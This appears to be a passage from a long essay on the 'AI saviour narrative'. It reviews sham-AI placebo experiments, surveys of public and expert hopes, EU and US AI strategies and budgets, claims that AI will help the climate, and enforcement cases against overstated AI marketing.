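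Three other teams promised people a result, or something close to one, by offering help from an AI that did not exist. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people scrambled words to solve. Some participants believed that an AI was reading their face and heart rate through a webcam and choosing puzzles to suit them, but the puzzles were not adapted to anyone.

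In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) flashed a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and asked people which of two letters they had seen. Participants wore electrodes on their fingers and believed that, for half of the task, an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress levels. About half had read that the system improved performance, while the others had read that it worsened performance, raised stress and was "unreliable".

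von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, ran a newer trial with an ordinary office mouse. "AI washing" means exaggerating how much AI a product contains. Each student used the mouse once as it was, once with supposed AI steering, and once with a fake sensor that seemed to read their body. The team even staged a small connection error to make the deception more convincing.

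They measured performance with Fitts' law, under which the time needed to hit a target rises with its difficulty in bits, log₂(*D*/*W* + 1), where *D* is the distance to the target and *W* is its width. A target 2 centimetres wide has a difficulty of 3 bits at a distance of 14 centimetres and 4 bits at 30 centimetres. If the mouse really helped, people would get through more bits per second.

In the table, *r* is a measure of effect size; psychologists usually call 0.1 small and 0.5 large.

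| Trial | People analysed | Effect on expectations | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first experiment | 255, in three groups | Higher if the AI supposedly responded to errors (*r* = 0.24); no clear effect if it supposedly read faces | No clear difference |
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | 75, each with and without the "AI" | Higher before the task (*r* = 0.64) and after it (*r* = 0.45) | 61.2 per cent solved with the "AI", 60.8 without |
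| Kloft and colleagues, laboratory | 64, of whom 58 for performance | Half a point above neutral on a seven-point scale | 7 milliseconds faster with the "AI"; 90.1 per cent correct against 89.4 |
| Kloft and colleagues, online | 90, all with the bad description | 0.6 to 1.1 points above neutral | Not measured |
| von Felten and colleagues | 28 students | Higher for both fake systems | No clear difference in speed, errors, workload or usability |

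The promise raised expectations in all three studies but hardly changed what people could do. In Kosch's second experiment, people expected to solve about 24 of 40 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it. They solved about 24 either way. Their forecasts happened to be more accurate with the false promise, because they underestimated themselves when they expected no help.

The small gains in speed and accuracy in Kloft's laboratory are weak evidence that belief improved performance. Participants were 7 milliseconds faster with the supposed AI, compared with 23 milliseconds faster just from reaching the second half of the session. If belief had caused the 7-millisecond gain, it should have been smaller among participants who said afterwards that they had not believed in the AI, but it was not. Only 27 of the 64 participants had fully believed in the AI.

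Kloft and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that negative descriptions do not change expectations. Their best estimate was that the negative description lowered expectations by almost half a point, though the margin of error just included zero. In the online follow-up, one group had to answer questions about the negative description correctly before continuing. This group still thought it would do somewhat better with the AI overall, but it did not expect noticeably more correct answers. The other group, which was given the description without the questions, expected about 20 more correct answers out of 200. Warnings can therefore work if people take them in, but a line of small print under a chat window probably has much less effect.

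These studies have other weaknesses. Kosch's team excluded almost a third of the people it recruited for the first experiment, mostly because they misunderstood the instructions, so that experiment's results describe careful readers. With 28 students, von Felten's team had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect on performance but could easily have missed a small one.

Using the system did little to correct people's belief in it. In Kosch's second experiment, participants rated their performance lower after the puzzles than before, but their ratings fell by about the same amount with and without the AI, so they still believed they did better with it. They couldn't see how they would have done on the same puzzles with the other system. A listener who believes Amodei's forecast has even less evidence to check it against, because it doesn't predict that cancer will be a thing of the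 past until the 2030s.

### Whether people hear the hedge

Experiments have also tested whether expressing doubt changes what people believe. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When the answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the engine less often and got more questions right. A more impersonal phrase, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that may have been due to chance. The participants were not patients, but the result supports the certainty rule because the hedge made them check the answers.

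A speaker who hedges may even gain credibility. In a study Jakob Jensen published in 2008, 601 students read news stories about cancer research and found the scientists more trustworthy when the scientists in the stories admitted the limits of their work. But those admissions were longer and harder to overlook than Amodei's "I think".

Candour can still make a chatbot less popular. In *CompanionSim* (2026), American participants rated chatbots that varied in how much they acted like companions. When a chatbot included disclaimers that it was an AI, people liked it less and had less "cognitive trust" in it, which is roughly confidence in its competence. But saying "I am an AI" is different from saying "this treatment may fail". The trust ratings also do not show whether the trust was deserved, and a fall in undeserved trust would be an improvement.

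### Frightening and hopeful headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction make people forget AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

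The frightening headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. It disappeared in the larger third experiment.

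The main measure in the first experiment was poorly worded. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, but a person may think AI is capable of causing a problem without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later experiments. The control group still read nothing, so reading anything about AI may account for part of the effect.

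Hoes and Gilardi give no separate effect for the hopeful headlines in the text of their article, though that effect would be more useful for judging promises. Researchers seem more interested in the effects of warnings. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for example, AI experts each read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three argued for taking AI safety seriously, and the other was an ordinary magazine article.

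The complaint about distraction also covers more than a headline's effect on readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open how such stories affect institutions, including where funding and regulators' attention go. A minister might spend the whole research budget on future dangers, or future cures, even if every voter were still worried about deepfakes.

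### Magic, God and the wish to use AI

The saviour narrative might appeal most to people who don't know how AI works. In "Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity" (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel combined survey data from 27 countries with several studies of Americans and found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. These people were more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need human qualities, such as writing a poem, though they did not think it more capable or more ethical than other people did. The pattern weakened or reversed for tasks that seem less human, such as analysing test results.

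This is the closest any experiment comes to the religious language of the saviour narrative, but feeling awe at a poem is very different from expecting rescue. The main weakness is that the researchers mostly measured people's knowledge of AI rather than changing it. People who know little about AI differ from experts in many other ways, some of which could explain their willingness.

In "Thinking about God Increases Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making" (2023), Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright reported eight experiments with 2,462 people. They prompted some participants to think about God, then asked whether they would take recommendations from an AI or a person on subjects ranging from food to dental treatment. Thinking about God made people more open to the AI. Karataş and Cutright attributed this to people feeling small and being reminded that humans make mistakes.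 They also considered whether AI and God seemed alike because both are mysterious, but found no support for that explanation. The effect, if real, therefore does not show that people see AI as godlike.

The effect may not be real. Don Moore, Juliana Schroeder and colleagues reported in the same journal in 2024 that they had failed to reproduce it. Psychology studies using brief reminders of religious ideas generally have a poor replication record, and it would be unwise to base any claim about the saviour narrative on this effect.

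### Faith in progress and care for the environment

Some critics of the saviour narrative worry that people who expect technology to fix the climate will do less about it themselves. Marijn Meijers and Bastiaan Rutjens found some evidence for this in "Affirming Belief in Scientific Progress Reduces Environmentally Friendly Behaviour" (2014). Participants who read a text affirming scientific progress were less inclined to act in environmentally friendly ways than those who read a text casting doubt on it. Meijers and Rutjens argued that progress makes the world seem orderly, so people feel less need to take control themselves. The samples were small by current standards, and the texts were about science in general rather than AI.

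An experiment with real money gave the opposite result. In 2016 Christine Merk and colleagues offered about 650 Germans the chance to buy carbon offsets. Some had first read about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, a clear example of a proposed technological rescue. If anything, they bought more offsets than the others. Perhaps the proposal alarmed them, whereas a cheerful text about progress reassures people. The effect of a promised rescue may depend on whether people like the technology, so nobody can assume that hopes for AI make people careless about the climate.

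### Experts and the public

In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. It published the answers in April 2025.

| Pew's finding | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years | 84% | 44% |
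| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years | 73% | 23% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |

The public was most hopeful about medicine, the field in which Amodei and Hassabis make their largest claims. But the survey counted both "very" and "somewhat" positive answers as "positive", which would include someone who expects slightly shorter waits for test results as well as someone who expects an end to disease. So the finding that most experts think AI will be good for medicine is no evidence that most of them share Amodei's forecast.

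Pew found its experts through AI conference programmes. They work on AI, and many earn their living from it, so they may be better informed than the public and also more inclined to view it favourably.

In another survey in June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Two-thirds thought AI should play at least a small part in developing new medicines, while 73 per cent thought it should play no part in advising people about their faith in God.

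### What people hope AI will solve

Hopes for AI vary a good deal by country. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of respondents in the United States were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16 per cent in South Korea were. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of about 24,000 people in 32 countries, 83 per cent of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos's online samples in some poorer countries contain too many educated city-dwellers, which may exaggerate the enthusiasm there.

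Ipsos also asked whether AI would make specific things better or worse over the next three to five years. Across all the countries, 55 per cent thought it would improve the time it takes to get things done, 38 per cent their health, 36 per cent their country's economy and 31 per cent the job market. These hopes are modest, but the question covered only the next few years, so it was unlikely to capture hopes such as the end of disease.

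In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 Americans to think of uses for two imaginary systems, one much like current chatbots and another from five to ten years in the future. Uses that addressed society-wide problems, such as climate change and hunger, made up 0.3 per cent of suggestions for the first system and 8.7 per cent for the second. Medical uses rose from 4.9 to 10.5 per cent. But about 39 per cent of suggestions for the future system still concerned personal life, including everyday chores.

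The survey's wording may have encouraged the larger hopes. It described the future system as having "expert-level knowledge or even better" and being able to solve problems creatively. The experiments with sham AI suggest that people tend to believe such promises.

Each participant then chose one use and considered what would happen if nobody ever developed it. Finally, they were asked whether the application "should or should not be developed", and 83 per cent said that it should. Mun and colleagues report that the 17 per cent who decided against development, about 50 people, often emphasised the benefits of non-technical solutions, such as more human contact and secure jobs. This does not show that the public prefers such solutions. When the researchers asked everyone about the benefits of doing without the AI, 26 per cent of responses mentioned less dependence on technology and only 2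 per cent mentioned other ways to solve the problem.

The best predictor of support for a use was how much harm people thought would follow from not developing it (a coefficient of 0.27, compared with 0.16 for the benefits of developing it). If the pattern holds more widely, Andreessen's claim that people will die without AI may persuade more listeners than a list of cures would. But the link is only a correlation, and people who already favoured a use may have exaggerated the harm of going without it. The participants came from a paid online panel. GPT-4 categorised about three-quarters of their written answers, and its agreement with human coders was moderate to substantial.

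### Hope in the laboratory and worry in the polls

The experimental and survey results seem to conflict. In the laboratory, participants expected an AI to help them even after reading that it would make them worse at the task. Yet about five times as many Americans tell pollsters they are mainly worried about AI as say they are mainly excited. Kloft and colleagues noticed the same contrast with British surveys, in which fear of AI outweighs excitement.

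Differences in the questions can explain much of this. The experiments asked people about their own score on a harmless task over the next few minutes, while the polls asked about daily life or the whole country. A man can expect AI to help him with word puzzles and also expect his daughter to lose her job to it. Participants in an experiment also hear from a trusted source whom nobody in the room contradicts, whereas people outside the laboratory hear Amodei's hopes, his warnings and his critics, often in the same article.

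The findings on knowledge conflict more sharply. In Tully's studies, people who knew less about AI were keener to use it, but in Pew's survey experts were far more positive about AI than the public. Both findings could be true, because willingness to use a tool differs from confidence in its effects on society, and people who make a career of AI are not typical of those who know a lot about it. Together, though, they rule out the simple view that teaching people about AI would lead them either to reject the saviour narrative or to accept it.

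Pew's repeated surveys provide the closest available evidence on the effect of years of saviour talk. In 2021, 37 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share rose to 52 per cent in 2023 and stayed close to 50 per cent through 2025. Andreessen, Altman and Amodei all published their most hopeful essays in that period. The promises therefore did not make the public hopeful overall, but they may have made it less worried than it would otherwise have been, since the same years brought ChatGPT, deepfakes and public warnings of extinction from the heads of AI companies.

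The experiments therefore support only the claim that a favourable description can raise trust and expectations during an experiment. To find out whether the effect grows or fades, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and record what they had heard about AI. MIT News reported in 2023 that Pataranutaporn's team hoped to run a longer study of how people's ideas about a chatbot change. Researchers could also use such a study to examine how people's hopes affect their behaviour, for example whether those who expect AI to end cancer soon still go to screening appointments.

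## Policy studies: how promises about AI enter strategies, budgets and law

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that the Commission now expected AI to approach human reasoning within a year. She said officials negotiating the current budget had expected this around 2050, so the next budget would have to adapt faster. Researchers asked the Commission for its evidence. The material it released included public statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

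Dozens of scientists asked her to withdraw the remark. It seems more plausible after the mathematical results of autumn 2026 than it did then, although "approach human reasoning" is vague enough to fit many results. But people who sell AI, or the chips it runs on, had supplied evidence for a speech about public money. Tech Policy Press' *AI hype is steering EU policy off course* makes a similar complaint about Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who claimed without evidence that machines now surpass human intelligence.

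### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations studies how claims about a technology's future influence funding, research and policy in the present. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) calls expectations "generative" because they guide people's work, make it seem legitimate and attract investment. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when investors must keep funding something nobody has yet shown to be useful.

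Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described in 1998 how a promise hardens. What begins as an option, they wrote, may come to function as "a requirement to be achieved", a passage that Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, apply to AI. The process has roughly four steps:

1. Somebody presents a technical possibility as a promise.
2. Others adopt it as a shared goal, often because they fear being left behind.
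3. The goal becomes a requirement. Researchers have to show progress towards it, and officials have to support them.
4. Money, jobs and reputations come to depend on it, so withdrawing is costly.

The Human Brain Project went through all four. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said in a public talk that scientists could build a human brain in a computer within ten years. In 2013 the EU chose his project as one of its two research flagships, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to its narrow aims and its management. The project then got new leaders, who shifted it towards databases and computing tools. The EU kept funding it until 2023, although it had given up on Markram's promise. The project produced a detailed atlas of the brain, but no simulated brain.

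Finishing a project can be sensible even when starting it was a mistake. Suppose a supercomputer costs £600 million to build and will be worth £250 million to the researchers who use it. Officials shouldn't start building it. But if they have already spent £400 million, they should finish it, because spending the remaining £200 million gets them a machine worth £250 million.

Governments do sometimes withdraw their promises. In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, because the previous government had announced them without setting the money aside. Ten months later it promised Edinburgh up to £750 million. The theory explains both decisions fairly well, since little money had been spent and the ministers who cancelled the projects had not promised them. But it would also have explained a decision to carry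 on, which makes it hard to test.

Formal forecasts are only part of the process. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, a later paper by van Lente, describes technical development as full of informal expectations. A minister is more likely to come across Amodei's forecast in a newspaper than in a study the ministry commissioned.

### What researchers found in the strategies

*Creating the Technological Saviour* (Brevini, 2021), a chapter in the collection *AI for Everyone?*, is the study closest to the saviour narrative. Brevini read the EU's main AI documents from 2018 to 2020, including two Commission communications, reports by an expert group and a white paper, and found three myths: that AI will solve humanity's biggest problems, that its arrival is urgent and unavoidable, and that it will surpass human intelligence.

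The first has the best support. In April 2018 the European Commission wrote that AI "is helping us to solve some of the world's biggest challenges", from chronic disease to climate change. It also pledged to raise annual AI investment under its research programme by 70 per cent, to reach €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020. The promise therefore came with a funding pledge, but "helping" is weaker than saving, and "saviour" is Brevini's word.

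Brevini's evidence for the third myth is thin. One quoted passage claims only that trained algorithms can classify some objects more accurately than people, which was true. Brevini does not explain how the quotations were chosen, and another reader might draw from the same documents a list of worries about safety and rights. The EU's 2024 AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, counts against Brevini's argument that the myths make alternatives impossible to think of. The complaint that EU documents avoid the question of who owns AI is better supported, because the Act regulates how companies use AI but largely does not address ownership.

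Bareis and Katzenbach compared 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, nearly all of them from 2017 to 2020. They read the documents closely, grouped the themes, and worked out how the themes formed a story. All four governments told much the same story, in which AI is coming whatever anyone does, the country's prosperity and security depend on it, its effects are uncertain, and national leaders must therefore take charge.

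In Bareis and Katzenbach's reading, international competition makes AI look like a saviour, and fear of AI then lets political leaders present themselves as saviours from its dangers. They also notice that these ideas are hard to reconcile, since leaders have little to decide if the technology is unstoppable.

The four governments wanted different things from AI. German officials stressed manufacturing, the French humanism, the Americans deregulation, and the Chinese social order. Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng later found in *Negotiating AI(s) futures* that companies, journalists and campaigners within the United States, China and Germany also disagree about AI's future, so a government strategy paper is a poor guide to what a whole country expects.

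Bareis and Katzenbach set out to include papers that governments had officially labelled as AI strategies, but their sample also contains a speech by Emmanuel Macron, a web page and a general American defence strategy. They support their themes with quotations and do not count how often each theme appears. Some quotations don't fully support their interpretation. They read China's plan as promising a technical fix for social problems, but the passage they cite refers to "new opportunities" and describes ageing and environmental limits as continuing serious challenges.

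*National Varieties of Artificial Intelligence Discourses* (2020) likewise found West European policymakers presenting AI as the answer to national challenges. In the newest study of this kind, *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (2026), Oleart and Flores Moleón coded three EU texts on eight points, such as the future each text presents as desirable and whether it treats AI as a problem or a solution. The texts were the AI Act, a voluntary code of practice from 2025 and the ethics guidelines that preceded both. They conclude that the EU has adopted the solutionism of the companies it regulates, partly because the code of practice gives those companies a role in overseeing themselves. However, as they acknowledge, the Act's preamble lists AI's benefits in one paragraph and its harms in the next, and solutionists in Morozov's sense do not normally discuss the harms.

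### Three manifestos and a borrowed warning

People who make promises about AI compete for officials' attention with people who warn about it. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three groups using one manifesto for each. The manifestos came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, from Andreessen, and from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded.

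| Text | Expected or desired future | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* | Superintelligence will probably wipe out humanity if anyone builds it soon | Governments agree to halt AI development or limit it strictly |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Technology and markets bring growth and abundance | Regulators stay out of the way |
| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* | Technology serves marginalised communities | Communities share control and can refuse harmful systems |

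Of the texts by Andreessen, MIRI and DAIR, only Andreessen's presents technology as a saviour. He wrote that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". MIRI's text predicts doom, while DAIR's rejects both the promise of rescue and the prophecy of doom. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such stories narrow the choices governments consider, but they examined no government documents and claim only that the stories could reach policy.

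Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI and Ethics*, make the stronger claim that stories of catastrophe are already shaping policy. The claim comes from their introduction, not from their research, which reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk and found many of them bold and poorly supported. Their best evidence for the claim is a September 2023 speech in which von der Leyen repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" that the Center for AI Safety, an American charity, had published in May.

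The charity's words certainly spread, but it is less clear that they changed the law. In December 2023 negotiators agreed to add rules for the most capable general-purpose models to the AI Act. Committees of the European Parliament had already voted for rules on such models on 11 May, 19 days before the charity published its statement.

The other examples Bareis and colleagues give are mixed. They cite a Californian bill on catastrophic risk, which the state's governor vetoed. They also say that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance brought existential risk to the centre of American policy. The second claim is hard to believe, because Andreessen calls people who fear that risk a cult, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

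### What the promises paid for

Recent government plans contain larger promises than the documents Brevini read. The table lists the outcome each government promised and what it funded or which rules it relaxed.

| Plan | Promised outcome | Funded or relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | Gains worth up to £47 billion a year if the country fully embraces AI | Easier planning for data centres in "AI Growth Zones"; a target of twenty times more public computing power by 2030 |
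| The EU's InvestAI and AI Continent Action Plan, February and April 2025 | "AI will improve our healthcare, spur our research and innovation" | A €20 billion fund for up to five very large computing centres; later, a delay to parts of the AI Act |
| America's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "a new golden age of human flourishing" | Faster permits and lighter environmental review for data centres; a review of past consumer-protection orders |
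| America's Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Twice the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade | A computing platform for the national laboratories; more than $320 million in early awards |

The British promise is the most carefully worded. "Up to" and "if" make it a forecast of the best case, although people remember the £47 billion. The American plan is much bolder. It says that winning the AI race *will* bring the golden age, and gives no date or measure for it.

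The Genesis Mission promises to double American research productivity within ten years. Donald Trump's order launching it compared it to the Manhattan Project but made it depend on money that Congress had yet to approve. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that American research productivity, measured as economic growth per researcher, had been halving about every 13 years, a fall of some 5 per cent a year. To meet its goal on that measure, the mission would have to turn this fall into a rise of about 7 per cent a year. Officials could choose a less demanding measure, such as the number of papers published, which AI would make very easy to double.

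Of the €200 billion announced for InvestAI in Europe, €150 billion consisted of pledges by private companies and investors. The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them until December 2027. The Commission had argued that the delay would help European companies compete. It also wanted the delay because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. The AI Continent Action Plan plainly puts competitiveness first, but it includes a help desk for companies trying to comply with the Act, so Green European Journal goes too far when it complains that the plan no longer mentions safeguards.

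In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The companies can do these things themselves, so the accord contains promises in Searle's sense and creates something like an obligation of means. But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to the Associated Press, vowed on the same day never to "stifle" AI.

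### The climate case

Climate change is the best test of the saviour narrative, because the emissions AI is supposed to prevent and the emissions it causes can both be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) lists AI as a "sustainability game-changer" among the strong new stories about the technology. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put it starkly in October 2024 when he said he thought the world would miss its climate goals anyway and "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it." If that bet fails, the world will be worse off than before, because much of the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime stays in the atmosphere for centuries.

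The most quoted estimate is that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030. The consultancy BCG produced this figure in 2021 from its experience with clients, which outsiders cannot check, and Google used it in a report the two companies published in 2023. In 2025 the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated more carefully that AI could cut emissions from electricity, food and road transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They expected data centres to add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Much of the estimated cut depends on people eating less meat and dairy and driving differently, with AI speeding up the change.

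The International Energy Agency (IEA) published lower figures in April 2025. It estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and caused about 180 million tonnes of emissions. It expected their emissions to reach 300 million tonnes by 2035, or 500 million if AI grew very quickly. It also estimated that existing AI tools would save 1,400 million tonnes in 2035 if people adopted them widely in industry, transport, buildings and energy.

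That condition matters most, because the agency warned that nothing under way would ensure such adoption and that the total effect might be marginal. The table shows the savings from partial adoption, assuming that they rise in proportion to it.

| Share of the IEA's adoption achieved | Saving in 2035 (million tonnes) | Net saving if data centres emit 300 | Net saving if they emit 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
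| 100% | 1,400 | 1,100 | 900 |
| 50% | 700 | 400 | 200 |
| 10% | 140 | −160 | −360 |

If data centres emit 300 million tonnes, AI breaks even at 21 per cent of the assumed adoption, and if they emit 500 million, at 36 per cent. These thresholds are too high in one respect, because they include emissions from other uses of data centres, such as storing photographs and streaming films. If only the growth in emissions since 2024 is attributed to AI, which is 120 million tonnes in the slower case, it breaks even at about 9 per cent.

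Even full adoption would cut the world's energy emissions by only about 5 per cent. That would be a large contribution from one technology, but the rest would need other measures.

The figures for electricity use are also more reliable than those for savings, because data centres' use is metered. In Ireland, data centres took 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 per cent in 2015, according to readings collected by the national statistics office. A saving has to be estimated, because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without AI.

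In 2023 Google and American Airlines reported on 70 test flights whose pilots used AI forecasts to avoid the air in which planes leave contrails, the thin clouds that trap heat. Satellite images showed 54 per cent fewer contrails than on comparable flights, though the planes that changed course burned about 2 per cent more fuel. Forecasts like these don't need a chatbot, or most of the data centres that companies are building for chatbots. Because the savings and the electricity use come largely from different systems, a government could encourage such forecasts without accepting all of that electricity use.

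AI can also raise emissions outside the data centre. In 2019 Microsoft and ExxonMobil announced that cloud computing and data analysis could help Exxon produce up to 50,000 more barrels of oil equivalent a day from one American field by 2025. If that were all oil, burning it would release nearly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Planet Critical, a newsletter, describes a similar case in Chile, where mining companies use machine learning to extract a finite resource faster. It also reports the philosopher Paul Schütze's argument that talk of AI and climate contains an "unspoken hope" that a superior intelligence will arrive and repair everything. America's AI Action Plan calls for building data centres without expressing that hope, and rejects "radical climate dogma".

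### Checking the companies' climate claims

In February 2026 the energy analyst Ketan Joshi published a review of 154 statements that AI benefits the climate, most of them from technology companies and the IEA. He found that 26 per cent cited published academic research and 36 per cent cited no evidence. He found no case in which a chatbot such as Gemini or Copilot had led to a large and verifiable cut in emissions. The well-supported claims were mostly about older kinds of machine learning that need less computing power. The environmental groups that commissioned the review had an interest in its findings, but anyone can check what the statements cite.

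A company can report much lower emissions than its electricity use causes. If a data centre uses 100,000 megawatt-hours from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, its electricity causes 40,000 tonnes of emissions. Accounting rules let the owner report zero under the "market-based" method if it buys enough certificates from wind and solar farms elsewhere, although it should also publish the larger figure. In 2024 the Guardian compared the two methods for data centres owned by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. It estimated that the data centres' emissions from 2020 to 2022 were probably more than seven times the companies' preferred figures.

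Total emissions have risen even by the companies' own accounts. Google reported that its emissions in 2024 were 51 per cent above their 2019 level, and Microsoft reported that its emissions were 23 per cent above their 2020 level. Both had set ambitious targets for 2030 before the boom in generative AI. The NewClimate Institute, a German research group that reviewed five large technology companies in 2025, concluded that such targets had lost much of their meaning. The rises suggest that a company's target is weak evidence of what it will do when missing the target becomes profitable, though they do not refute the claim that AI will save more emissions elsewhere than it causes.

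### Where the law restrains a promise

A company that breaks the sponsor rule in an advertisement may also break the law if its claim is specific enough to test.

| Company and authority | What the company claimed or sold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions; US Securities and Exchange Commission | Investment advice that relied on AI in ways it did not | Paid $400,000 between them in March 2024 |
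| Pieces Technologies; Texas | Medical software with fewer than one "severe hallucination" in 100,000 | Settled in September 2024 without a fine; agreed to disclose how it measures accuracy |
| DoNotPay; Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | "The world's first robot lawyer" | Paid $193,000; order final in February 2025 |
| Workado; FTC | A detector of AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy, which scored 53 per cent on general writing | Order final in August 2025; must have evidence for such claims |
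| Rytr; FTC | A writing tool that could produce detailed fake reviews | The FTC set aside its own order in December 2025 |

In the first four cases the authorities objected to a claim about what a product could already do. Rytr's case was about what customers might do with the tool, which makes it the weakest of the five as consumer protection. It is also the clearest example of a government plan affecting the law. The AI Action Plan had told the FTC to review its past orders and drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation, and the commission cited the plan when it dropped the Rytr order.

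Forecasts are harder to police. American securities law protects companies from many lawsuits over forward-looking statements that carry meaningful warnings, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. Amodei made his remark about cancer in a video for such an offering. That doesn't make the remark unlawful. An investor who sued would have to show that it was misleading and that it mattered to the value of the shares, and Anthropic could respond that Amodei said "I think" and that its prospectus included warnings.

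European consumer law is stricter about medical claims. It bans companies from falsely saying that a product can cure an illness, and a regulator does not have to prove that anyone believed them. A firm would break this rule if it told the woman with cancer that its chatbot would cure her, but probably not if it told her that AI would end cancer by 2036, because it would not be selling her a cure.

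Since 27 September 2026 the EU has also restricted green promises in marketing to consumers. A company that advertises future environmental performance needs a detailed and realistic public plan, which an independent expert must check regularly. A similar rule would suit promises about AI in general. But the EU rule doesn't cover speeches or reports aimed at politicians, so it would not apply to many of the claims that Joshi collected.

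### The case for public promises

Defenders of government plans can reply that someone has to make a promise before anyone will build. Suppose an electricity company is deciding whether to run a power line to a proposed data centre. It gains £3 million if the centre opens and loses £2 million if it does not, so it should build only if the chance of opening is above 40 per cent. The company puts the chance at 30 per cent, while the data centre's owners are waiting to see whether there will be a line. If a credible government plan raises the company's estimate to 50 per cent, the company builds the line and the owners build the centre.

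The chip industry may be the best example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chip makers and their suppliers came to treat the forecast as a schedule, each expecting the others to keep to it, and from the 1990s they wrote it into shared plans. The prediction came true partly because they planned around it. The same steps went wrong in the Human Brain Project, but chip engineers could check their progress every couple of years and already knew roughly what to try next.

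A false promise can persuade the electricity company as well as a true one, and if the data centre never opens, households may have to pay for the line. So the reply supports promises that people have good reason to believe, and governments can make those without guaranteeing what AI will do. In 2007 several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries at a set price if manufacturers produced ones that met the specification. The donors promised only to pay. Companies produced the vaccines, and economists who helped develop the idea later estimated that these had saved 700,000 lives. The companies were already close to a suitable vaccine, so the pledge may account for only part of that benefit. But it is a good model for the sponsor rule, since a government could offer to pay for an Alzheimer's drug in the same way without promising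 that AI will find it.

### Whether the promises caused the decisions

Studies of documents can show what a government promised and what it did next, but they rarely show that one caused the other. Katzenbach said in HIIG's *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI as a public* (2019), an interview from the Berlin research institute where he worked, that national strategies were full of visions but short of concrete measures, and that their effect on policy was "hard to evaluate for now". *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review that covers his later study with Bareis, finds that such work reveals what institutions want, but that further evidence is still needed on what they carry out.

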